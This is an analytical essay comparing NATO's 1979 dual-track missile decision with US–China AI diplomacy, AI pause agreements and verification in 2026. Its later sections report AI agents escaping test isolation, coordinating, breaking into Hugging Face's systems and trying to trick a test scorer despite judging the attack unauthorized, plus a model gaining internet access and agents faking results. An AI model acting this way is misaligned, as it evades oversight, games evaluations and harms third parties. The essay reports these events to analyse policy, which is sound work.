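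If both presidents agreed to this, they extended the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But no written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control in general but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Another question in the Czech article is whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If approving a whole operation is enough, the agreement might hardly restrict Hegseth's new command.

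Trump's "joint guardrails" are even vaguer. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) treats the announcement as a real change, since Trump had insisted that regulation would help China catch up. But he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them. He told Fox News he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. At the summit in Shenzhen, he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

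It is unclear whether officials held the AI exchange due by November. Trump and Xi plan to meet again on 14 and 15 December in Miami. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German market report, lists AI regulation among the expected topics.

### The comparison with 1979

| | NATO, December 1979 | United States, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arming track | 572 missiles for Western Europe | More capable AI models and more data centers, with export controls to slow China |
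| Offer in return for restraint | A possible change in the planned deployment, of unstated size | None announced |
| Deadline | None in the text, but the first missiles would be ready in 1983 | None for limits on AI |
| Link between the tracks | NATO would review its needs in light of the talks | None announced |
| Verification | Any limits had to be verifiable | None announced |
| Role of allies | NATO members other than France decided together, and five were to host missiles | Washington sets the export rules and applies them to companies in other countries |

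The arming track is much more developed than the other, as the last two rows show. The export rule requires suppliers to keep records of who owns a data center's customers and to treat missing information as a warning sign. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the understanding on military AI.

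Washington also depends on other countries differently than it did in 1979. Belgium and the Netherlands could then delay their share of the missiles, which gave them influence over the policy. In 2026 the United States needs countries such as Malaysia and Singapore to keep chips from reaching Chinese users, and the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Those governments therefore have a reason to comply, but no say in what Washington asks of Beijing.

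### Has Washington offered to forgo anything?

In a conditional offer, the United States would name something it would give up and the Chinese limit it wanted in return. Neither the September agreement nor the statements after Shenzhen contain such an offer. When CNBC asked Bessent how Washington could limit military AI while trying to win the race, he called these "two very different" matters and said the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition.

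That agreement comes closest to mutual restraint, since each government would agree not to let AI launch a major operation by itself. But it would change little if neither military had planned to do so, and both could still build whatever systems they like.

Trump told Fox News that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The timing of this easing of chip controls would depend on how fast American chips improve, not on whether China accepts limits on AI.

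The administration does trade export controls for concessions. In October 2025 the United States suspended an extension of its technology controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*, a Greek report that draws on the *Financial Times*, describes the terms. The bargain shows that Washington will negotiate over technology controls when it badly wants something, in this case minerals, and that China has leverage of its own.

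Export controls on chips could serve as leverage in talks about AI, but Washington would have to offer to relax controls already in force, whereas NATO threatened a deployment that Moscow could still hope to prevent. Such an offer is harder to make if officials believe that every chip sold helps a dangerous rival. Supporters of Reagan's missile defense program similarly thought no Soviet offer could justify giving it up.

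Bessent seems to regard the American lead in AI itself as leverage. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he says he doubts there would be talks if China were ahead. He also says Washington will set standards based on American practices and values and then spread them to the world. A lead may help persuade Beijing to negotiate. But the Soviet Union usually made concessions to stop a particular weapon, and the Trump administration has not offered to stop anything.

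Neither track is therefore conditional on the other, which is an advantage for preventing accidents. An incident channel that depended on progress on chips could close when tension was high and the two governments most needed it, much as the missile talks broke off in November 1983. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, but Xi still met Trump that week and called for cooperation on AI safety.

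The disadvantage is that the controls give Beijing no reason to limit its own AI. They may still work as insurance, because a larger lead would help the United States if talks fail. But if Chinese leaders expect the controls to stay no matter what they concede, they will put their effort into making chips at home.

### What confidence-building measures achieved in the Cold War

Erica Lonergan, a scholar of international security, argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that arms control is the wrong standard for the September agreement. She argues that a dialogue and an incident channel would not restrain either country's progress or change the balance between them, and that they lack enforcement and verification. She classes them instead as confidence-building measures. She wrote two weeks before Bessent described the agreement on military decisions.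 That agreement covers how armies use AI, so it goes beyond communication, but it is still not arms control by her criteria.

Such measures are easier to adopt than treaties. They are not binding and, in the United States, do not need approval from Congress, as Lawfare points out. Trump would not have to bargain for Senate votes as Kennedy did for the test ban. A later president could drop them just as easily.

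The Cold War record suggests that direct communication between rivals has modest but real benefits. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in the Mediterranean, President Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft flying toward the ship were only going to investigate. A Soviet commander watching them on radar might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

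Other measures did not cover the activity that caused alarm. The Helsinki agreement of 1975 provided for 21 days' notice of maneuvers with more than 25,000 troops, but Able Archer was exempt because its forces were imaginary. The AI incident channel could have a similar gap if the governments do not decide in advance what counts as an incident. Each might report a cyberattack by an escaped model but not a military test that looks like preparation for war.

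Sometimes these measures also prepared the way for arms control. In the Stockholm agreement of September 1986, the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military activities on its territory, weeks before Gorbachev agreed in principle to missile inspections at Reykjavik. He might have agreed to those without the Stockholm agreement. Stockholm also came eleven years after Helsinki, so the example supports starting early more than expecting quick results.

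The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argued in May that military AI was the most tractable subject for US–Chinese talks. It thought talks could, at best, keep AI from setting off crises and help leaders stop escalation into conflict. Because the risk of an accident is a serious drawback of a hedge, even modest measures may be worth having, provided that officials use them.

The new US-China dialogue on AI may not last. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, draws on the two militaries' long-running consultations on maritime safety to conclude that such talks can survive if officials meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and see some practical or strategic value in attending. The September agreement set a date for only one further exchange and covered the "risks and benefits" of AI, which could include almost anything.

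The dialogue also grew out of trade talks, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. At the end of November, Beijing announced export controls on some robots and their components, to take effect on 29 December. Restrictions on selected AI products may follow. A new trade dispute could end the meetings at which officials have so far discussed AI.

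## What readiness to resume would mean for a pause in AI development

Nothing the United States and China announced in 2026 would stop either country from training a more capable AI model, but some researchers have worked out what a pause would require. In a mutual pause, both countries would stop making their models more capable but could keep using the ones they had. Each would want to be able to restart quickly if the other cheated, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted with nuclear tests in 1963. Because most of the equipment would stay in use, this readiness should be easier to maintain for AI than for atmospheric testing, but cheating would also be easier.

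### What a country would have to keep ready

Gan (2026) notes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of such a pause, that AI companies use the same chips to serve customers, make models more capable and make them safer. A pause would end only the capability research. Customers would keep paying for the data centers, whereas only the government paid for the Pacific test sites.

| What must be ready | What would keep it ready | How it could help a cheater |
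|---|---|---|
| Chips | Serving customers and doing safety research | Operators could switch them to training |
| Power | The same data centers | A secret project would not need new power plants |
| Staff | Safety research | Small groups could work on banned methods |
| Saved models | Storage, which costs little | A secret project could start from the best existing model |
| Training code | Small test runs | The tests could double as research |

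Staff skills and training code would probably deteriorate first. Engineers who spent years on other work would lose practice with very large training runs, and old code might fail on newer chips. The surest way to test whether developers could still resume would be to train a model.

### How quickly companies restarted in 2026

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 gives some idea of how fast an intact program can restart. The company stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it used AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems and repaired the weaknesses they found.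 Because the 11 days include these repairs, the restart itself may have taken much less time.

OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, as it described in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

The companies chose these pauses themselves, kept their staff and machines, and could restart when they thought it safe. After a treaty pause of several years, a government would have to establish that its rival had cheated, decide to respond, and then restart a program that had been idle for much longer. A quick restart may also leave problems unresolved. OpenAI barred internet access during frontier training, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that in late October two outside groups,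 METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system.

### Does keeping chips ready defeat the pause?

A government that broke the agreement could restart just as quickly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a draft agreement led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, and want a halt that could last decades.

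Their draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, somewhat below what many recent models needed. Authorities would have to approve and monitor runs above 10²². Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in service might make a breakout too fast to stop. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Their proposal still keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and relies on inspection and enforcement.

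Dismantling would also leave a country that complied unable to restart quickly, but that country would have years to respond to a breakout. A pause can therefore work if both countries are ready to resume and inspectors detect violations quickly, or if neither is ready and a breakout would be slow. It is most dangerous for a country that has let its readiness decay while its rival has stayed ready.

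Small-scale research is harder to control than large training runs. Better methods have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued through a three-year pause, a training run at the legal limit could match one that would have needed 27 times as much computing when the pause began. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

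The draft agreement limits how ready a country can be to resume, because inspectors would allow medium-sized training runs only with approved methods. Engineers could use these runs to check that old code still worked, but not to develop the methods they would want after a restart. Keeping researchers at the forefront of their field would probably defeat a pause, but keeping chips ready need not, provided inspectors can see what the chips are doing.

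### What a seven-month lead would allow

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Suppose the United States had a seven-month lead when a mutual pause began, and China then broke the pause. If the United States took two months to detect this and one month to restart, and lost one month of its lead for each month it remained paused, its lead would fall to four months. More generally, the remaining lead is *L* − *s*(*D* + *R*), where *L* is the original lead, *D* the time to detection, *R* the time to restart, and *s* the number of months of lead the rival closes per month.

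| Original lead (months) | Rival's speed | Detection (months) | Restart (months) | Remaining lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Restarting a month sooner would help the United States as much as detecting a violation a month sooner. If American readiness decayed until a restart took six months, China would be a month ahead by the time the United States resumed training, even though inspectors had caught the violation early.

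The original American lead is disputed. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the performance gap "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. That percentage does not translate directly into months, but if the lead is close to zero, a rival that cheats will be ahead before any response begins. A country outside the agreement might also start from a freely downloadable model. By Epoch AI's measure, such models were about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026.

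China would have no such margin if the United States cheated. It would start seven months behind and, with the same delays, would be ten months behind by the time it restarted. China would therefore have reason to demand faster detection than the United States needs.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

The assumption that a lead shrinks by one month per month is only a rough guide. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. This learning, which Gan calls diffusion, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If research speeds are constant, the follower catches a leader that has stopped in ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops.

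Gan takes a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These figures imply that diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. If the catch-up time is again twice the lead, a country that starts seven months ahead would still lead by about four and a half months after three months without progress, slightly more than in the simple example. After seven months, it would be about two months ahead instead of level.

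Growing compute, by contrast, shortens the time a cheater needs to catch up. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, and that its research capacity doubles every year. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same while both comply, but a country that starts cheating later has more chips. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two.

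In the model, both governments in such an agreement pay for monitoring, and either can cheat. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts development and the race resumes. The governments keep the agreement voluntarily only if monitoring is good enough to make cheating unattractive and costs neither country more than it gains from the pause. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring deterrence requires, until one of the governments would rather race.

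In Gan's main example, the agreement lasts 18.9 months if the other country can restart immediately, 14.8 months if restarting takes one month, and 10.9 months if it takes two. Each month of delay therefore shortens the agreement by about four months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

Gan's monitoring is meant to deter cheating, not to guarantee that the leader keeps its lead. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating has a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater within 12 months and takes about 31 months on average to find one. Finding a cheater in two months on average, as in the worked example, would require about nine times as much monitoring as either government would pay for. A government that wants to be sure of keeping its lead would have to value the pause much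 more than Gan assumes, or find cheaper ways to inspect.

The threat to restart must also be believable, because readiness does not deter a rival that expects the government not to use it. A government that thinks an AI race would probably end in catastrophe may prefer to keep waiting even after it catches a rival cheating. In Gan's simulation, a full-speed race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would not restart during the first six months of the pause, so no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Safety research then lowers the danger enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement holds only until month 10.4.

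These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the governments' payoffs for illustration. The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, but in the simulation, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats is overtaken for a time and still reaches the most advanced level first. The result also depends on how similar the countries are. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and no agreement could begin at the baseline cost of monitoring.

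Compute growth matters at least as much as restart speed. If compute doubled every three months, the main example would last only 10.9 months, the same as with a two-month restart delay. An agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would remove the cause of the shrinking response time while leaving existing data centers ready to resume. Inspectors would then have to track chip production and installation, as Scher and colleagues propose.

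### Leaving openly

A country may also leave an agreement without cheating. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such an agreement should end. He assumes that NATO's members and China accept a ceiling on the computing power used to train a model, and that no signatory can physically shut down another's AI development. The ceiling would slow progress but not stop it, because data and methods would keep improving.

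Finke reviewed the exit terms of arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organization to propose conditions for raising the ceiling. If the parties did not agree on conditions in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Five years is far longer than the 19 months in Gan's main example, although Finke's agreement would let signatories keep making some progress.

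A signatory could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period with a particular case in mind, in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to compete and starts building a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so signatories could leave the agreement before that country was ready to train.

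If a country honored the notice period, its rivals would have four months to prepare and could take two months to restart without falling behind. But the notice period would not help against a country that trained in secret before announcing its withdrawal.

A known end date would also let developers spend the agreement's last months preparing for a surge. Finke warns that governments might then have to restrict the preparations too, which would be harder to enforce. A country could describe stockpiling chips and planning large training runs as readiness to resume. Finke would raise the ceiling gradually, so developers would gain less from a surge on a particular day.

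### Readiness that does not look like a breakout

Because preparations to respond and preparations to cheat look so similar, a country that stays ready has to reassure its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies the related problem of how the United States, if it develops powerful AI, could convince other countries that it will not use that AI to threaten their survival. The paper does not discuss a pause, but some of its mechanisms could apply to one.

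They argue that spending money to show good intentions would not work, because an aggressive government would spend it too. The penalty has to fall on a government that breaks its word. One of their ideas is for the United States to place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

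During a pause, such an arrangement would make cheating harder without taking the chips out of service. But it would weaken readiness, because the United States could not resume development on those chips after a Chinese violation unless the host allowed it. The agreement would need to settle in advance who decides whether a violation has occurred.

Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties, citing the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under that agreement, once a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to continue relief. A pause could use a similar rule, with its limits lapsing after a reported breach unless the parties voted to keep them. Governments could then restart development without first negotiating over whether they were allowed to. Patell and Guest recognize that a false alarm could be disastrous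 if punishment is automatic, and in a pause, one mistaken report could restart the race.

All of this depends on inspectors being able to rule out secret projects. Patell and Guest think it is extremely difficult to prove that a country has no powerful AI systems hidden from its rivals, and that doing so might require tracking large amounts of compute across the United States. They also think Washington is very unlikely to accept their more ambitious mechanisms today.

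## Where arming and negotiating fails as a model for frontier AI

The difficulty of proving that a country has no secret AI project is only one reason to doubt that a Cold War hedge would work for frontier AI. NATO also had three advantages, most of which are missing for AI. It could store missiles with little risk that they would do harm on their own, it knew years in advance what it would deploy, and it bargained over weapons that crews could crush while inspectors watched.

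### Building can cause the disaster

Cold War missiles were involved in accidents, such as the one with a Pershing II at Heilbronn in 1985, but no missile could launch itself or leave its base on its own. An AI system, however, can act while its developers are still training or testing it, as hundreds of AI agents did in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software, using fewer safeguards than in its public products to see what they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents meant to work in isolation got around the controls, exchanged messages and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took over part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI described these as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

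Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack. Most were trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they hoped to defeat. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized, but they continued.

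OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June, but staff decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

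The arming track of an AI hedge could cause a disaster before talks fail, even if no government decides to use what it has built.

One reply is that the danger depends on how carefully companies build. The July attack exposed limited private data and did not affect OpenAI's customers, and the company has since tightened its isolation and monitoring. A hedge could fund such precautions as well as capability. But OpenAI ran the test partly to learn which safeguards its models needed, and such tests become riskier as the models improve. The company also expects many other models, including freely downloadable ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Neither American caution nor an American decision to stop building would remove that danger.

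### The payoff table with a risk from building

The earlier payoff table can show how much this matters. Suppose that building frontier AI carries a 1 percent chance of a loss of 1,000. This adds an expected loss of 10 to both arming alone and the hedge. As before, *p* is the probability that the rival is willing to accept limits, and all the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Original expected payoff | Building adds a 1 percent risk | An unwilling rival creates that risk anyway |
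|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate only | 30*p* − 20 | 30*p* − 20 | 40*p* − 30 |
| Arm only | −5*p* | −5*p* − 10 | −5*p* − 10 |
| Hedge | 8*p* − 2 | 8*p* − 12 | 8*p* − 12 |

In the third column, the hedge beats negotiating alone when 8*p* − 12 exceeds 30*p* − 20, which means *p* is below 4/11, or about 0.36. That threshold was about 0.82 with no such risk and about 0.59 with the 0.5 percent risk of accidental war. The hedge still beats arming alone when *p* is above about 0.15. If the risk from building rises to nearly 1.5 percent, the two thresholds meet and the hedge is no longer the best policy at any value of *p*.

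This calculation assumes that a government avoids the loss by negotiating alone, which is false if the rival keeps building, because an AI disaster that starts in one country could harm both. The last column assumes that an unwilling rival builds whatever happens, and that the total risk is 1 percent whether one country builds or two. Negotiating alone then also loses 10 when the rival is unwilling, and the hedge is better up to a *p* of about 0.56. At even odds, the hedge scores −8 against −10 for negotiating alone, whereas in the third column it was worse, at −8 against −5.

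But if two projects carry twice the risk of one, the threshold falls back to 0.36. Before using this objection to choose a policy, a government would therefore need to estimate how much its own project adds to the danger its rival will create anyway, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

### Four years for missiles, months for AI

Nearly four years passed between NATO's decision and the first deployments, and the weapons in dispute barely changed. In 1987 Gorbachev agreed to destroy the SS-20, the same missile Schmidt had complained about ten years earlier.

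METR measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete about half the time, in hours of work for a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a jump from about five hours to about 12 between two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the second number literally, because its margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

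NATO could leave its offer open for four years, but an offer about a particular AI model would be badly out of date by then. METR's original chart showed the length of tasks AI can complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, task length would grow about 4,000-fold in four years. Even at the slower pace Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025, a little under two doublings a year, it would grow about a hundredfold. Neither trend is certain to last that long.

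Diplomacy has not sped up to match AI progress. Sullivan (2026), who was President Biden's national security adviser at the time, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year.

Progress may also be speeding up. In the autumn of 2026 METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR's main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The researchers attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from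 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The evidence is therefore stronger for some acceleration than for a doubling.

The best reply is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks there than the charts suggest, and that at OpenAI the length of those tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicted. METR's latest tests partly support him. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of their designs useful.

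Even so, slower progress would not solve the negotiators' problem if they could not measure it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A ceiling on capability requires a measure that both governments accept. Limits on chips or data centers would be easier to define and slower to go out of date, though better training methods would gradually weaken them.

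### A lead that might last

The United States and the Soviet Union could accept limits on long-range nuclear weapons partly because each could destroy the other even if one had slightly more warheads. A small advantage in AI might matter much more if the leading country could use its systems to pull further ahead.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines how this affects even a modest agreement. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, imagines the United States and China declaring large training runs in advance and letting monitors observe them, without either having to stop developing AI. Both might want this warning if they expected any lead to be temporary. But a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to warn a rival it could otherwise surprise.

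METR's findings at Anthropic make this worry more concrete. Suppose the United States starts seven months ahead and AI doubles the speed of its research, while Chinese research continues at the old pace. After a year the lead would be 19 months, measured at the old pace, or about 12 months if the speedup were 1.4 times. If Chinese companies gained the same speedup, the gap in capability would not widen. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with Chinese companies, so its report cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

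The political scientist James Fearon offers the strongest reply in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that countries would remain vulnerable to nuclear attack even if one of them had AI that matched or surpassed human abilities. An attack meant to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons would have to succeed the first time, without a realistic test. A weaker country could cut its command systems off from outside networks, or smuggle bombs past a missile defense. The leader in AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon concedes he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but he doubts nuclear weapons would be the main concern by then.

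If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons would still provide the mutual vulnerability that AI does not. But his argument can reassure only governments that believe it. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they expect a technology to do, even if they are wrong. A government might attack first if it thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons.

Some Cold War agreements were reached despite an uneven balance, as the lopsided cuts in the INF Treaty show. But Nixon's refusal to trade away missiles with multiple warheads is a discouraging precedent for bargaining with the leader in a new technology.

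### What inspectors could count, and what else they would see

Inspectors under the INF Treaty could measure the objects they inspected. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a detector that distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by the neutrons their warheads emitted. They argue that no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

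A National Institute for Public Policy paper that rejects counting and capping AI describes the contest as one over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. But most of these inputs are physical, which is why many verification proposals start with them.

Daley agrees that large data centers are fairly visible, but draws three warnings from the history of arms control. The first is that inspectors can learn secrets while checking compliance. An inspector checking whether a data center stayed below a training limit might also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its chips, which sites do military work, and how a company organizes its research.

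His second warning is that better monitoring technology catches more cheating but also extracts more secrets from the same data. Even a series of narrow reports could reveal the timing of a company's experiments. A government would also have to consider what future AI systems might infer from records its rival kept.

Daley's third warning is that science cannot determine how much undetected cheating is acceptable. He thinks each side in the test ban talks was making a political judgment when it proposed a number of yearly inspections. Opponents of a complete ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it would be.

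In Daley's account, these problems make one another worse. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents cite that doubt to demand more inspections, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

The same conflict arose in the Anthropic study, even though the company had invited the investigators, who worked in the same country and shared its concern about fast progress. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid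 Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Chinese inspectors could expect to see less, since they would come from a rival country.

The most detailed answer comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They propose six largely independent ways of checking projects that use thousands of AI chips for months:

- security features built into the chips, which could record traces of what the chips do;
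- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs of activity;
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Companies could fit some versions of the second and third to existing chips. To protect secrets, trusted computers would analyze the data and report only whether a country's declarations were accurate. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) also name secrecy and the burden of proving a negative as obstacles, but they think verification may be workable.

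Using several methods to detect violations helps much only if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation would together have about a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³). The combined chance would be little better than 30 percent if one loyal, well-guarded workforce could defeat all three.

Only the verification methods that rely on people could start soon. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the chip features and devices until researchers make substantial progress. The Soviet biological weapons program shows that a large workforce can keep a secret for a long time.

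Detection must also come early. Daley writes that a system that discovers a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the finished model provides "information, not a warning", so he wants continuous monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance.

Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of all arms control agreements have no oversight, so weak verification need not rule out an agreement on AI. But it limits how much either country can safely give up under one.

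### Companies build the systems and sell them

NATO's governments controlled the missiles they threatened to deploy, but private companies build frontier AI, largely to sell it. Their models therefore improve whether or not the US government wants more leverage over China at the time. The government also cannot promise China restraint unless it can make those companies comply.

Fujimoto and Benz recount that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified three main differences between AI and nuclear weapons: AI is under private control, it is digital, and it advances faster. According to the Arms Control Association article on preparing limits early, leading AI companies can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. So far the Trump administration has encouraged these companies to police themselves on safety.

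The companies sometimes favor slowing down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and the head of Nvidia disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Yet METR found that Anthropic's progress was accelerating during the same period. A company may sincerely want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone, like a government in an arms race.

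But governments can bind companies by law. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet monitors watched a privately owned rocket plant in Utah, and the export rule of November 2026 restricts what American companies may sell. Daley expects AI developers, cloud providers and chip manufacturers to carry out much of any agreement.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggest giving companies a reason to help through an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its common standards would make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Companies that joined could charge governments more and would avoid being shut out of profitable markets. A cartel would have less influence over developers who release their models for free, since nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

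This objection is weaker than it first appears, at least for the United States, because Washington can regulate American companies. But Beijing would have good reason to doubt an offer Washington made before adopting such rules.

### Knowledge cannot be handed back

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could see that a missile was gone. A government that gave up an AI model could delete it in front of inspectors, but the inspectors could not be sure that no copy remained. The engineers would also remember how they had made it. After the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, which took it out of use without deleting it.

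This is the strongest objection to using a model as a bargaining chip, because a government can trade something away only if its rival can confirm that it is gone. A government also could not give up a model's dangerous uses and keep the rest, because, as Sullivan notes, the same model can advance science and help to cause "terrifying lethal effects".

The 1963 test ban and the INF Treaty restricted what governments did with their weapons knowledge but did not remove that knowledge. An AI agreement could similarly restrict large training runs or the number of chips.

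Fast progress makes restrictions on new training runs more valuable. If a model is outdated within a year, a country that skips the next training run makes a real concession, even if it keeps all its old models.

Access to computing power could be traded too. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage suggests making access to new chips, chip design tools and large-scale cloud computing depend on verified safety standards. If a country broke the rules, suppliers could end exports or switch chips off remotely. Rented computing is easier to withdraw than delivered chips. Cutting off access could stop further gains, but the country would keep whatever it had already learned.

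### What survives the objections

The objections are strongest against a direct copy of the 1979 decision, in which Washington would plan a powerful AI system, set a date for it and offer to cancel it in return for Chinese limits. The system could cause harm during testing and might be outdated before the talks ended, and inspectors could not confirm that it was gone.

Schelling's rule that a threat needs a believable promise still applies, but Washington would have to promise something that it controls and Beijing can observe. Access to chips and cloud computing meets those conditions better than a promise to delete a model.

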